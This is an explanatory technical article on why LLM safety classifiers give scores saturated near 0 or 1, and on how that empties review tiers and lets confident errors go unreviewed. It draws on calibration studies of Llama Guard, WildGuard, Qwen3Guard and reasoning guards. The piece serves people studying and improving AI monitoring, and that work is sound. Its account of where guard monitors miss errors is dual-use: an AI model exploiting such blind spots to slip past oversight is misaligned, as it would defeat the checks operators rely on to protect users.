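# Saturated confidence in safety classifiers and the loss of graded review

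## What do a safety classifier's score and a review tier mean?

A safety classifier is a model that reads a message and labels it safe or unsafe. Companies that run chatbots use one to check what users ask, and often another to check what the chatbot answers. Many newer classifiers, such as Meta's Llama Guard, are language models that developers have trained further on examples of harmful and harmless text. These are called guard models.

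Most safety classifiers give each message a label and a score between 0 and 1, which is the probability that the message is unsafe. In principle, an operator can use the score to let low-scoring messages through, block high-scoring ones, and send those in between to a reviewer. But many guard models score nearly every message at or very near 0 or 1, which is known as saturation. Reviewers then receive almost no messages, and some of the classifier's mistakes go unreviewed because their scores are too close to 0 or 1.

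### Where the score comes from

Some classifiers compute their score with a classification head. The network turns the message into a list of numbers h, a small layer g turns that list into a single number, and the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) maps that number to a score between 0 and 1. ResponseGuard, which Na (2026) describes in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, computes its score p = σ(g(h)) in one pass, without generating text.

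Other guard models write their verdict as text, and the score has to come from the word they are about to write. Before a language model emits a token (a word or a piece of one), it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, keep only the logits of the two label tokens, "safe" and "unsafe", and rescale them so that the two probabilities sum to one:

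p = e^(z_unsafe) / (e^(z_safe) + e^(z_unsafe))

*OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) uses the same formula in a product that lets the operator choose a cut-off for each request. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) appends the opening of a structured answer to the prompt to ensure that the next token is the label, then reads the logits at that point. The two probabilities usually sum to nearly one, so the rescaling changes little.

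Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by e^(z_unsafe) gives

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(z_unsafe − z_safe)) = σ(z_unsafe − z_safe)

The score is therefore also a sigmoid, and it depends only on the gap between the two logits. This gap equals log(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds of "unsafe", where p is the score. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so they are better for comparing extreme scores. A gap of 0 means a score of 0.5, a gap of 2 means 0.88, a gap of 5 means 0.993 and a gap of 10 means 0.99995. Increasing the gap from 10 to 20 adds less than 0.00005 to the score, so a dashboard can show 1.000 for two messages whose log-odds are far apart.

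Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models from Alibaba, has a different kind of middle tier. It can label a message "controversial", which according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. Wang and Li object, fairly, that an operator has to accept or reject all controversial messages together. They also claim that the model's token probabilities are useless for setting a cut-off. That seems too strong, since *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), a paper on a rival guard, reports calibration figures for Qwen3Guard, which can't be computed without probabilities.

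### Allow, review, block

A simple three-way rule sets two cut-offs on one score. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, tested such a rule with Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for yes-or-no judgments. Prompts that scored below 0.30 went straight to the chatbot, and the system blocked those that scored 0.90 or above. For prompts in between, the chatbot wrote an answer and Jev checked it before release.

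Graded review worked on these benchmark prompts. Of the 970 tested, 79 needed the extra check, and they were mostly ones a person would want checked. The band included 43 of 250 harmless prompts and 33 of 200 unsafe ones from XSTest, a benchmark that pairs innocent questions containing alarming words with truly unsafe counterparts, but only 3 of 520 prompts from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests that Jev scored 0.98 on average. When the researchers narrowed the band to 0.60–0.78 and slightly lowered the cut-off for answers, the number of checks fell from 79 to 28.

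Published rules are not always so tidy. Hassan and Hossain (2026), in *BanglaVeilGuard*, built a guard for prompts in Bangla that divides its probability among three classes: unsafe, safe, and "safe-sensitive", meaning harmless questions on delicate subjects. Their rule runs in order:

1. Refuse if the probability of "unsafe" is at least 0.43.
2. Otherwise, review if the uncertainty is at least 0.45, where uncertainty means 1 minus the largest of the three probabilities.
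3. Otherwise, allow.

Step 1 applies its cut-off to the unsafe score, while the review cut-off applies to uncertainty. A prompt with probabilities of 0.10 for unsafe, 0.48 for safe and 0.42 for safe-sensitive therefore goes to review, although 90% of the probability is on harmless classes. In a guard with only two labels, the same cut-offs would leave no review tier, because uncertainty reaches 0.45 only when the score is between 0.45 and 0.55, and step 1 has already refused every prompt that scores 0.43 or higher.

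A review tier also needs a reviewer. Hassan and Hossain's experiments had none, and prompts in the review tier got a fixed refusal or a request for clarification, so the tier worked as a second way of not answering. Elsewhere the reviewer is usually a stronger and slower model. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), from Anthropic, a probe that takes little compute reads the chatbot's internal activity and selects exchanges for a second-stage classifier. The pipeline in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) has three stages, from a text-pattern filter to a large model, and each stage returns "block", "allow" or "escalate". *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) uses a single monitor that applies more computation to a message only when the score lies between τ and 1 − τ. Na suggests passing uncertain cases to a heavier model or to a person.

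Adding a reviewer can be worse than having none. *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to review suspected prompt injections (hidden instructions meant to hijack a chatbot), with its cut-off set to miss as few attacks as possible. The model flagged 98.6% of the harmless inputs in the calibration data.

### Calibration, ranking and the other yardsticks

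A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies: of the messages it scores 0.7, 70% are unsafe. Papers often put this in terms of confidence, the larger of p and 1 − p, so that a score of 0.02 is a 98% confident "safe". The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts messages into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps by bin size:

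ECE = Σ (|B_m| / N) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Here B_m is the set of messages in bin m and N is the total number of messages. Suppose a classifier labels 80 messages with 95% confidence and gets 72 right, and labels another 20 with 60% confidence and gets 12 right. The ECE is 0.8 × |0.90 − 0.95| + 0.2 × 0, or 4%.

ECE is an imperfect measure of calibration. Chatterjee and Barber (2026) note in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* that no one can estimate the true ECE with guaranteed accuracy without making assumptions about the data, and that binned versions are approximations. Bin counts also vary between papers, so comparisons are safest within one paper. More fundamentally, Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026) argue in *Beyond ECE* that ECE counts a five-point gap the same at every confidence level. Such a gap raises the error rate from 45% to 50% at 55%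 confidence, but doubles it from 5% to 10% at 95% confidence. They prove that ECE can be close to zero even when a classifier makes a few very confident errors. For this reason, *Safety Reconstructed* also measures overconfident errors, the share of all examples that a guard gets wrong with more than 90% confidence.

Ranking is separate from calibration and depends only on the order of the scores. A classifier can be judged on whether unsafe messages score above safe ones, and on whether its correct decisions come with more confidence than its wrong ones. The common measure for either is AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn pair, one from each group, is in the right order (0.5 is a coin flip). *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) gives an example of how much ranking and calibration can differ. Model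 A predicts stock movements with 95% accuracy and attaches a confidence of 0.95 to every prediction. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which predictions are wrong. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. It is badly calibrated, with an ECE of 40%, yet an investor who ignores every prediction at 0.4 never loses money.

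AUROC averages over all possible cut-offs, most of which are useless in practice because an operator cannot accept blocking one harmless message in ten. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is the share of unsafe messages a classifier catches when the cut-off is set so that it flags only, say, 1% of safe messages. Chegini and colleagues found that using this measure can lead to a very different assessment of a classifier. One of their guards, a Llama model that wrote out its reasoning first, caught 76.9% of unsafe text and flagged 15.3% of safe text at the default cut-off of 0.5, but caught only 13.8% of unsafe text at a 1% false-positive rate.

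Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, set out the two standard measures for systems that pass some cases on. Coverage is the share of cases the classifier decides itself. Selective risk is the error rate among those cases. Lowering coverage should lower the risk. For example, Galil and colleagues show an image classifier that is wrong about 5% of the time overall, but about 0.5% of the time on the 80% of images where it is most confident. Geifman and El-Yaniv note that this trade-off depends only on the order of the confidences. Lan and colleagues add that selective risk is not enough in security work, because missed attacks and false alarms differ in how much harm they do and because reviewers make mistakes.

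### Three faults that are easy to confuse

*Saturation* means that scores cluster at the two ends of the range, whether or not the decisions are correct. *Miscalibration* means that scores don't match observed frequencies. *Poor ranking of errors* means that wrong decisions have confidence as high as correct ones. A classifier can have any of these problems without the others, although people tend to treat them as one problem called overconfidence.

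A perfect classifier would give every unsafe message a 1 and every safe message a 0. Its scores would be fully saturated and perfectly calibrated, and it wouldn't need a middle band because there would be nothing to review. Galil and colleagues describe a calibrated Model A that cannot rank its errors below its correct decisions, and a Model B that ranks them perfectly but is badly calibrated. A saturated guard may also rank well, for example if its errors have log-odds of 8 and its correct decisions have log-odds of 15, but the operator has to look at the log-odds to find out.

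So saturation does harm only when errors also get extreme scores, as they often do. Na measured a guard with 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1, and it kept only about a tenth of its recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A service handles a million messages a day, of which 10,000 are unsafe, and its reviewers can check 5,000 of them. It can choose between two classifiers. With a single cut-off at 0.5, each makes 1,000 misses and 3,000 false alarms a day, so both are 99.6% accurate. One classifier spreads out its scores. The other is saturated and, to three decimals, gives 987,200 messages a score of 0.000 and 11,000 a score of 1.000.

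The operator sends to review every message that scores at least the lower cut-off and less than the upper one.

| Lower and upper cut-off | Spread: messages in review | Spread: errors among them | Saturated: messages in review | Saturated: errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 and 0.70 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 200 | 80 |
| 0.25 and 0.70 | 5,600 | 2,160 | 220 | 85 |
| 0.001 and 1.000 | 60,000 | 3,700 | 1,800 | 300 |

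With the spread classifier, cut-offs of 0.30 and 0.70 send reviewers exactly as many messages as they can review in a day, including half of all errors. If the reviewers are always right, the error rate among the messages decided automatically falls from 0.40% to 0.20%. An operator who hires one or two more reviewers can move the lower cut-off to 0.25, which sends them 600 more messages.

With the saturated classifier, the same cut-offs yield 200 messages, and the reviewers run out of work by mid-morning. The operator widens the band to cover every score from 0.001 to 0.999, but it still contains only 1,800 messages, including 300 of the 4,000 errors. Extending the band down to 0.000 raises the total to 989,000 messages, and extending it up to 1.000 instead raises the total to 12,800, so no pair of cut-offs yields close to 5,000.

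The saturated classifier would also look fine in a calibration report. Its ECE is about 0.4%, because nearly all traffic is harmless and the classifier is nearly always right about it. This is an example of the problem Martin-Maroto and colleagues complain about.

The size of the review tier matters so much because most of the money goes to review. *Escalate or Close* (2026), a study of two-tier screening for attacks on websites, calculates the break-even point. If the slow tier examines 1% of harmless traffic, it costs more than the fast tier once one examination costs more than 100 fast checks. At Jev's price, 100 fast checks cost $0.003, and having a person read one message costs more than that.

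### When a middle band is usable

A middle band is of use to reviewers if it passes three tests.

The band must be small enough for the reviewers to handle and hold a disproportionate share of the errors. The spread classifier's band has 0.5% of the traffic and 50% of the errors. The saturated classifier's widest band also passes this test, with 0.18% of the traffic and 7.5% of the errors, but it leaves 3,700 errors outside the band.

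The operator must be able to widen or narrow the band in small steps. The saturated classifier doesn't allow this, because the next size up from 1,800 messages is 12,800.

The band must also stay a predictable size from day to day. *Escalate or Close* describes a system that was set to escalate 5% of harmless traffic and escalated between 4.2% and 5.5% in testing, which gives an idea of what is achievable on similar data. The band's size is much less predictable when a cut-off lies right beside a large pile of scores. If a change in users' habits moved just 1% of the saturated classifier's pile from 0.000 to 0.001, its widest band would grow overnight from 1,800 messages to about 11,700, more than twice what the reviewers can read.

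## How close to 0 and 1 are the scores of current guard models?

Most guard models with published score distributions put the bulk of their scores below 0.1 or above 0.9, and one puts almost all of them at 0 or 1. Some models don't follow this pattern. The evidence is limited because most studies report calibration error and few report how the scores are distributed.

Nearly all the evidence comes from models with public weights, since outsiders need the logits to compute a score. Liu and colleagues left commercial moderation services out of their study because their outputs can't simply be read as probabilities. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) tested several such services in *SEA-SafeguardBench* and found that they often return a category such as "Low" or "High", or a whole number from 0 to 7, so how saturated the underlying scores are is unknown.

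### Nine guards on twelve benchmarks

Liu and colleagues tested three generations of Llama Guard, a "defensive" and a "permissive" version of Nvidia's Aegis guard, WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI, two classifiers from the HarmBench project, and a guard called MD-Judge. All nine can judge a chatbot's responses, and six can also judge users' prompts. Of the twelve benchmarks, seven contain prompts, four contain responses, and one consists of attempts to get past a chatbot's safeguards, a harder setting covered in a later section. Because each guard has its own list of harm categories, the researchers reduced all labels to safe or unsafe.

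The researchers then plotted each guard's confidence. On WildGuardMix, a test set with 971 safe and 754 unsafe prompts, the original Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence. Even an operator who sent every score between 0.1 and 0.9 to review would see only a minority of the prompts. Across several test sets, the researchers judged six of the nine guards overconfident: the three Llama Guards, WildGuard and both HarmBench classifiers. The exceptions were MD-Judge and the two Aegis guards, though even the permissive Aegis guard, whose scores were less extreme, made noticeably more predictions above 90% confidence than below it.

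None of the nine guards was well calibrated. WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, at 11.4%. The other guards averaged between 16.1% and 28.5% on prompts and between 17.8% and 28.0% on responses. The same guard's ECE could also vary widely between datasets. WildGuard's was 4.4% on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 harmful prompts, and 33.8% on a set of prompts that OpenAI published for testing moderation. The original Llama Guard had an ECE of 9.0% on the OpenAI set but 68.1% on 239 harmful requests from HarmBench. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its accuracy on the HarmBench requests was at most 32%, which means it labelled at least two-thirds of them safe.

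Less extreme scores didn't mean a lower expected calibration error (ECE). The permissive Aegis guard's scores were less extreme than WildGuard's, but its average ECE on prompts was higher, at 22.0%.

In a small side experiment, the researchers gave each guard a prompt consisting of a single space. WildGuard labelled it safe with 99.5% probability, Llama Guard 2 with 98.9% and Llama Guard 3 with 90.5%. The permissive Aegis guard gave 53.1%, about what one might want from a classifier with no evidence. WildGuard's answer is defensible because a blank message is harmless, but its log-odds for safe are above 5 on a prompt with no content. When the prompt was the single word "unsafe", WildGuard still gave 92.0% for safe, while the original Llama Guard gave 18.2%, down from 75.5% for the single space.

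### Newer guards

*Safety Reconstructed* extends the evidence to 2026 with calibration figures for thirteen guards, including Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard. The paper presents one of the thirteen, LLaDA-Guard, which compares how well each label explains the text instead of predicting the label directly. LLaDA-Guard had the best figures, but its developers have a stake in the comparison.

Besides ECE, the paper reports log loss, the average of −ln(probability given to the correct label). The loss for a wrong verdict grows without limit as confidence approaches 100%. It is 2.3 at 90% confidence and 11.5 at 99.999%. A guard that gave every message a score of 0.5 would have a log loss of 0.69.

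The table shows a selection. The first two columns of figures are averages over seven datasets. The last two cover only PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a question about killing a mosquito.

| Guard | ECE | Log loss | False alarms on PHTest | ECE on PHTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 0.33 | 12.1% | 15.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 0.47 | 5.2% | 7.5% |
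| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 0.48 | 23.0% | 23.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 11.8% | 0.35 | 26.7% | 29.5% |
| NemoGuard 8B | 12.6% | 0.50 | 19.7% | 30.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7% | 1.69 | 6.8% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 0.48 | 19.8% | 23.5% |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 16.1% | 0.51 | 2.0% | 12.1% |

Llama Guard 4 stands out for its log loss, which is more than twice that of a guard that outputs 0.5 for everything, although its ECE is unremarkable. The paper also gives it a Brier score, the mean squared difference between the score and the correct label, of 0.127. For a fully saturated guard, the Brier score equals the error rate. If about 12.7% of Llama Guard 4's verdicts are wrong and nearly all of the log loss comes from those, the average log loss on a wrong verdict is roughly 13, which corresponds to log-odds of about 13 in the wrong direction.

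The PHTest columns allow another check, which the paper doesn't make. Every prompt in that set is harmless, so a guard that gave only scores of 0 or 1 would always be 100% confident and would be wrong only when it raised a false alarm. Its ECE would therefore equal its false-alarm rate. The two figures differ by 0.2 points for Llama Guard 4 and 0.8 for WildGuard. These small gaps fit with Llama Guard 4's log loss and WildGuard's histograms, but they don't prove saturation, because deviations can cancel out. The gap is more than ten points for NemoGuard and ShieldGemma 27B, which is possible only if many of their scores are well away from 0 and 1. Qwen3Guard falls in between, at 3.7 points.

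*Safety Reconstructed* reports that LLaDA-Guard also makes few errors with more than 90% confidence. A review band from 0.1 to 0.9 would miss these errors. Qwen3Guard makes substantially more of them, even though it ranks unsafe text above safe text better than any other guard in the comparison.

In another experiment in the paper, the researchers revealed XSTest prompts to each guard a tenth at a time and recomputed the score after each step. The conventional guards often jumped from a low score to near-certainty when a suspicious phrase such as "credit card details" appeared, sometimes when the rest of the sentence made it innocent. The researchers had expected confidence to build gradually, and LLaDA-Guard's scores did rise more smoothly.

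The two studies' figures aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that guards have improved since 2024. Liu and colleagues measured an ECE of about 14% for Llama Guard 3 on three prompt benchmarks, and *Safety Reconstructed* reports 7% to 8% for the same guard on the same benchmarks. The difference must come from details such as the prompt template or the binning. The comparison is fair within the newer paper, where Llama Guard 4 does worse than Llama Guard 3 on both ECE and log loss.

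### Guards that reason before they judge

Some recent guards write out an argument before they give a verdict. This usually improves accuracy, and it makes saturation much worse.

Chegini and colleagues provide the cleanest evidence because they compared a model with itself. They trained Llama-3-8B on about 128,000 examples, each with a written argument and a label. They then ran it on nine safety benchmarks in two ways, once letting it write its argument before the label and once making it give the label immediately. The version that wrote its argument first is the guard whose recall fell to 13.8% at a 1% false-positive rate. It was the more accurate of the two, but at that false-positive rate the version that gave the label immediately caught 40.0% of unsafe text.

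The score distributions explain the reversal. When the model reasoned first, its scores were mostly below 0.1 or above 0.9, even when it was wrong. When it answered immediately, many scores fell between 0.3 and 0.7, and its wrong answers tended to have lower confidence. HarmBench responses are an extreme example. With reasoning, the model flagged 44.1% of the safe responses at the default cut-off, and so many of these scored near the top that a cut-off strict enough to reduce the false-positive rate to 5% caught only 0.4% of the unsafe responses.

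The cost of reasoning varies a great deal between models. These are the average recalls at a 1% false-positive rate for the trained guard and for four models that had no special training as guards:

| Model | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, trained as a guard | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.5% | 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 30.4% | 32.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 24.1% | 36.1% |
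| QwQ-32B | 16.8% | 30.6% |

The loss is only about two points for the untrained Llama and the smaller Qwen model. Training on written arguments widened Llama's gap from 2 points to 26 by lowering recall with reasoning and raising recall without it.

To see where the certainty comes from, the researchers interrupted the reasoning after each token and read the label's probability at that point. In one example, a harmless prompt started with a 9% probability of being unsafe and ended at 99%. Averaged over all the false alarms, the probability climbed steadily as the reasoning went on and ended close to 1. Every curve had to end above 0.5 because the researchers selected cases the model got wrong, but that selection doesn't explain why the curves ended near 1.

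Reasoning also corrected far more mistakes than it caused. Llama-3-8B wrongly flagged 1,095 safe examples without reasoning, and with it the model cleared 705 of those and wrongly flagged 63 new ones. But the operator loses the chance to find the mistakes that remain.

Na found that 99.8% of GuardReasoner-VL's scores were at 0 or 1. This guard model has 3 billion parameters and processes both text and images. It also generates about 238 tokens of reasoning before each verdict.

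### Why a verdict after an argument is nearly certain

A guard that reasons first doesn't compute the probability that the message is unsafe. It computes the probability that the next word is "unsafe" given the message and the argument it has just written. If x is the message and c is one possible argument, the two are related by

p(unsafe | x) = Σ p(c | x) × p(unsafe | x, c)

where the sum runs over all the arguments the guard might have written. The score that the operator sees is p(unsafe | x, c) for the single argument that the guard happened to write. By its last line, that argument has usually stated or strongly implied the conclusion, and the label only has to agree with it. A language model that has just written "this request seeks instructions for a crime" has very little doubt about the next word.

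Suppose a guard's reasoning about a borderline message would lead to "unsafe" in 70 runs out of 100. Ideally the score would be 0.7, but in any single run it is perhaps 0.99 or 0.01, depending on which way the reasoning went. The uncertainty is in which way the reasoning goes, so a single score doesn't show it.

Averaging the guard's scores over several runs would recover few intermediate scores, because the guard is not only certain once it has written an argument but also argues for the same side almost every time. When Na had the guard write its argument again, up to five times per input, two runs reached different verdicts in only 2.5% of cases for text and 7.8% for images. If a share q of all possible runs ends in "unsafe", two runs disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), which is at least 42% when q is between 0.3 and 0.7. An average disagreement of 2.5% therefore means that at most 6%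 of the text inputs (0.025 / 0.42) could have an averaged score between 0.3 and 0.7. For images the limit is about 19%.

Na takes this as a sign that the verdict may be largely settled before the model starts writing its argument. Na also found almost no correlation (−0.03) between the length of an argument and whether the verdict was right. The example that climbed from 9% to 99% seems to contradict the idea of a settled verdict, since that model's first reading was clearly "safe". Both findings can be true if a model leans towards "safe" when it has to answer at once, but produces much the same argument for "unsafe" whenever it can write first. The findings also come from different models, so they may not conflict.

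### Asking the guard how sure it is

If the label's probability is always close to 0 or 1, an operator might instead prompt the model to write out its confidence. The resulting numbers look more reasonable but are mostly less useful.

Chegini and colleagues asked QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, to add a confidence between 0 and 100 to each verdict. They compared these stated figures with the probabilities of the label tokens:

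| Average recall at a 1% false-positive rate | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Label probability | 16.8% | 30.6% |
| Stated confidence | 15.5% | 10.0% |

Reasoning improved the stated scores somewhat, but on average they never did better than the label probabilities. On several benchmarks, recall was zero. The researchers attribute this to the models using only a few distinct values. The stated and computed scores put examples in roughly the same order, with an average rank correlation above 0.8. But when hundreds of messages share a score of 95, a cut-off has to include all of them or none. An operator who wants to widen a review band in small steps has the same problem as with a saturated score, except that the messages cluster at 95 instead of 100.

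Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, found a similar trade-off with six general-purpose language models. Each classified about 1,400 items and rated its confidence from 1 to 10. For all six, the stated confidence was better calibrated than the token probability. With Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 8.6% for stated confidence and 19.5% for token probability. But stated confidence was worse in all six at separating wrong answers from right ones, which is what matters when choosing items for review.

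### Where the middle isn't empty

Several results count against the idea that every guard is saturated. The most direct is that Llama-3-8B, trained as a guard, gave many scores between 0.3 and 0.7 when it gave a label without first writing an argument. All its training examples put an argument before the label, so the unfamiliar format may explain some of these intermediate scores. A guard trained to answer immediately might not produce as many. WildGuard and the Llama Guards answer immediately, and their scores are closer to 0 and 1.

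Na's own guard, ResponseGuard, is better evidence. Na trained it on the same 123,093 examples as GuardReasoner-VL but left out the reasoning. Its average confidence was 89.5% on text and 83.5% on images, and its expected calibration error was 4.3%. The design of its last layer may partly explain these results, because it compares the message with a few stored reference points and can only produce log-odds between -10 and 10. The two guards also differ in their underlying model and training objective, as Na acknowledges, so we can't attribute the whole difference to leaving out the reasoning.

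Tasawong and colleagues varied the cut-off for three models on their benchmark, which covers English and seven Southeast Asian languages. They tracked F1, which combines the share of unsafe items caught with the share of flags that are correct. If a guard's scores were all at 0 and 1, moving the cut-off between them would not change F1. For ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3, F1 was highest with a cut-off near 0.1 and fell a lot as the cut-off rose, so these guards must have given a fair number of unsafe items scores between 0.1 and 0.5. F1 barely changed for Gemma 3 27B, a general-purpose model that the researchers used as a guard without further training, and the model flagged too much at every cut-off.

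The same study found that the scores in the middle don't belong to the items that people find difficult, which limits their use for graded review. Four annotators labelled each item in one part of the benchmark. Where they reached no clear majority, for instance on criticism of Thailand's royal family, the item got the label "sensitive". These items are natural candidates for a human reviewer, and a sensible guard would score them near the middle. All three models instead frequently scored them as clearly safe or clearly harmful, including the two guards whose results had changed so much when the cut-off moved.

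The evidence on false alarms is somewhat more encouraging. *Safety Reconstructed* tested guards on harmless prompts containing words typical of prompt injection. On the 113 prompts with three such words, Granite Guardian raised 12 false alarms with an average confidence of 71%, and Qwen3Guard raised 4 with an average of 78%. A review band up to 0.9 would probably have caught many of these. Llama Guard 4 was more extreme even here, with three false alarms averaging 90%. The counts are too small to support firm conclusions, and false alarms are the less dangerous kind of error.

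Hu compared guards with general-purpose models on the same items, about half of them harmful. On benchmarks that don't overlap with their training data, the four guards (Llama Guard 3, WildGuard, ShieldGemma 9B and an Aegis guard) had an average ECE of 13%, against 20.5% for the six general models. Llama-3.1-8B accounts for a good part of the difference, because it flagged 85% of harmless content and had an ECE of 37%. Leaving it out of Hu's figures for all seven benchmarks lowers the general models' average from about 21% to about 17%, which is still worse than the guards' average. All six general models were also overconfident, so using an ordinary chatbot as the judge doesn't avoid the problem.

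Saturation is common but not inevitable in guard models. It is nearly total in the one reasoning guard with an exact count, and probably severe in Llama Guard 4. It is strong but incomplete in WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, and considerably weaker in the Aegis guards, NemoGuard, ShieldGemma 27B and ResponseGuard. Published measurements are too coarse for an operator choosing among these guards. Histograms typically group all confidences between 90% and 100% in one bin, which covers log-odds from 2.2 to infinity. A guard that gives most messages a score of 0.93 therefore looks the same as one that gives them 0.99999, although the first leaves an operator far more room to set a cut-off. An operator can find out which kind a guard is only by running it on their own traffic and plotting the log-odds.

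## Why does fine-tuning push the scores to the extremes?

Fine-tuning is the further training that turns a language model into a guard model. It pushes scores towards 0 and 1 partly because of how it measures error and partly because of the labels. The language model may also be overconfident before fine-tuning starts. Computers round the scores, and some chatbots may learn to write answers that are easy for a guard model to classify.

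Some of these causes only stretch the scale. They move every message's log-odds further from zero but keep the messages in the same order, so an operator can shrink the values again later. Other causes destroy information by giving a doubtful message and an obvious one the same score or putting them in the wrong order, and no later adjustment of the score can undo this.

### A loss that never reaches zero

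Fine-tuning changes a model's weights in small steps, each of which aims to lower a quantity called the loss. The usual choice for classifiers is cross-entropy, which for one message is −ln(probability given to the correct label), the same log loss that appeared in the comparison of guards. If the correct label is "unsafe" and the model's log-odds are z, then

loss = −ln σ(z) = ln(1 + e^−z)

slope = −1/(1 + e^z)

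The slope is the change in loss for a small increase in z. It is negative for every value of z, so training on this message alone always raises the log-odds. Training on a safe message alone always lowers them.

| Log-odds | Score | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | −0.119 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0067 | −0.0067 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | −0.000045 |

When the log-odds of an obviously unsafe message rise from 5 to 10, the loss on that message falls by more than 99%, but the operator gains nothing.

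Other examples can limit this growth, because a change that lowers the loss on one message may raise it on another. They don't limit it when the data are separable, meaning that some setting of the weights classifies every training example correctly. In a linear classifier, the log-odds are the weights w multiplied by the message's features x. If w classifies every example correctly, 2w does too, and it doubles all the log-odds and lowers every loss, so no finite w minimizes the loss.

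Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out how fast the weights grow. They studied linear classifiers that learn by gradient descent with a fixed step size, and proved that after t steps the weights are approximately

w(t) ≈ ŵ ln t

where ŵ points in the direction that leaves the widest gap between the two classes. The loss meanwhile falls in proportion to 1/t. The log-odds of the examples closest to the boundary grow like ln t, so raising them from 5 to 10 takes about e^5, or 150, times as many steps. An example three times as far from the boundary gains log-odds three times as fast. Late in training, then, the direction of the weights hardly changes while their size keeps growing. This is almost pure stretching.

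Guard models are far more complicated than linear classifiers, and developers usually stop training after a few passes through the data. Soudry and colleagues point out that Adam, a popular alternative to plain gradient descent, can move the weights in a different direction. The theorem explains why log-odds tend to grow, but it can't predict how large they will be in a particular guard.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, observed a similar process in a real network. They trained a 110-layer image classifier to sort small pictures into 100 categories. Partway through training, the error rate on test pictures was still falling, from 29% to 27%, but the log loss began to rise because the network was getting worse at estimating how likely it was to be right.

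Suppose a classifier gets 98 of 100 test messages right and 2 wrong, all with log-odds of 5 in favour of the label it chose. Its average loss is 0.107. If more training doubles all the log-odds to 10, the loss falls by less than 0.007 on each correct message and rises by about 5 on each wrong one. The average loss rises to 0.200, while accuracy stays the same. This increase doesn't show up on the training data if the classifier already gets every training message right.

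Guo and colleagues also found that larger networks had higher calibration errors, and that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced these errors. More weight decay kept improving calibration well past the point where accuracy was best. We would expect this if growing weights caused the errors, because the penalty gives the loss a minimum at finite log-odds. The researchers don't claim to have proved cause and effect.

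The evidence for guard models is less direct. LLaDA-Guard makes fewer confident errors, which *Safety Reconstructed* attributes to its indirect way of scoring labels, but the guards in that comparison also differ in their training data and underlying models. Fine-tuning on safety labels doesn't always lead to saturation, as Na's ResponseGuard shows. Cross-entropy almost certainly contributes to saturation in guards, but how much it contributes in any one of them is unknown.

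### Labels that hide disagreement

Cross-entropy pushes the log-odds towards infinity only if the label is certain. Suppose 100 people judge a message and 70 of them call it unsafe. A developer could train on the share, 0.7, which is known as a soft label. For a score p, the loss is then

loss = −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

The derivative of the loss is −0.7/p + 0.3/(1 − p), which is zero at p = 0.7, where the log-odds are only 0.85. The loss is 0.61 there and 1.39 at a score of 0.99, so training would lower an overconfident score. Training on the 100 judgments one by one has the same effect because the average loss is the same.

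Many developers instead train on the majority vote, a hard label. The loss for this message is then −ln p, which is lowest at p = 1, and the 30 people who called it safe have no influence on the score. Guo and colleagues cite the rule that expected log loss is lowest only when a model's probabilities match the true ones, but a majority vote replaces the true 0.7 with a 1 before training begins.

People disagree a great deal about whether a chatbot's answers are safe. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, asked 123 people in the United States to rate the same 350 chatbot conversations, and kept the ratings of 104 after removing careless raters. In these conversations, people were trying to provoke the chatbot into giving bad answers. Raters answered questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, and a single "yes" made the rating unsafe. Of the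 36,400 ratings, just over 60% were safe, 33% were unsafe and 6% were unsure.

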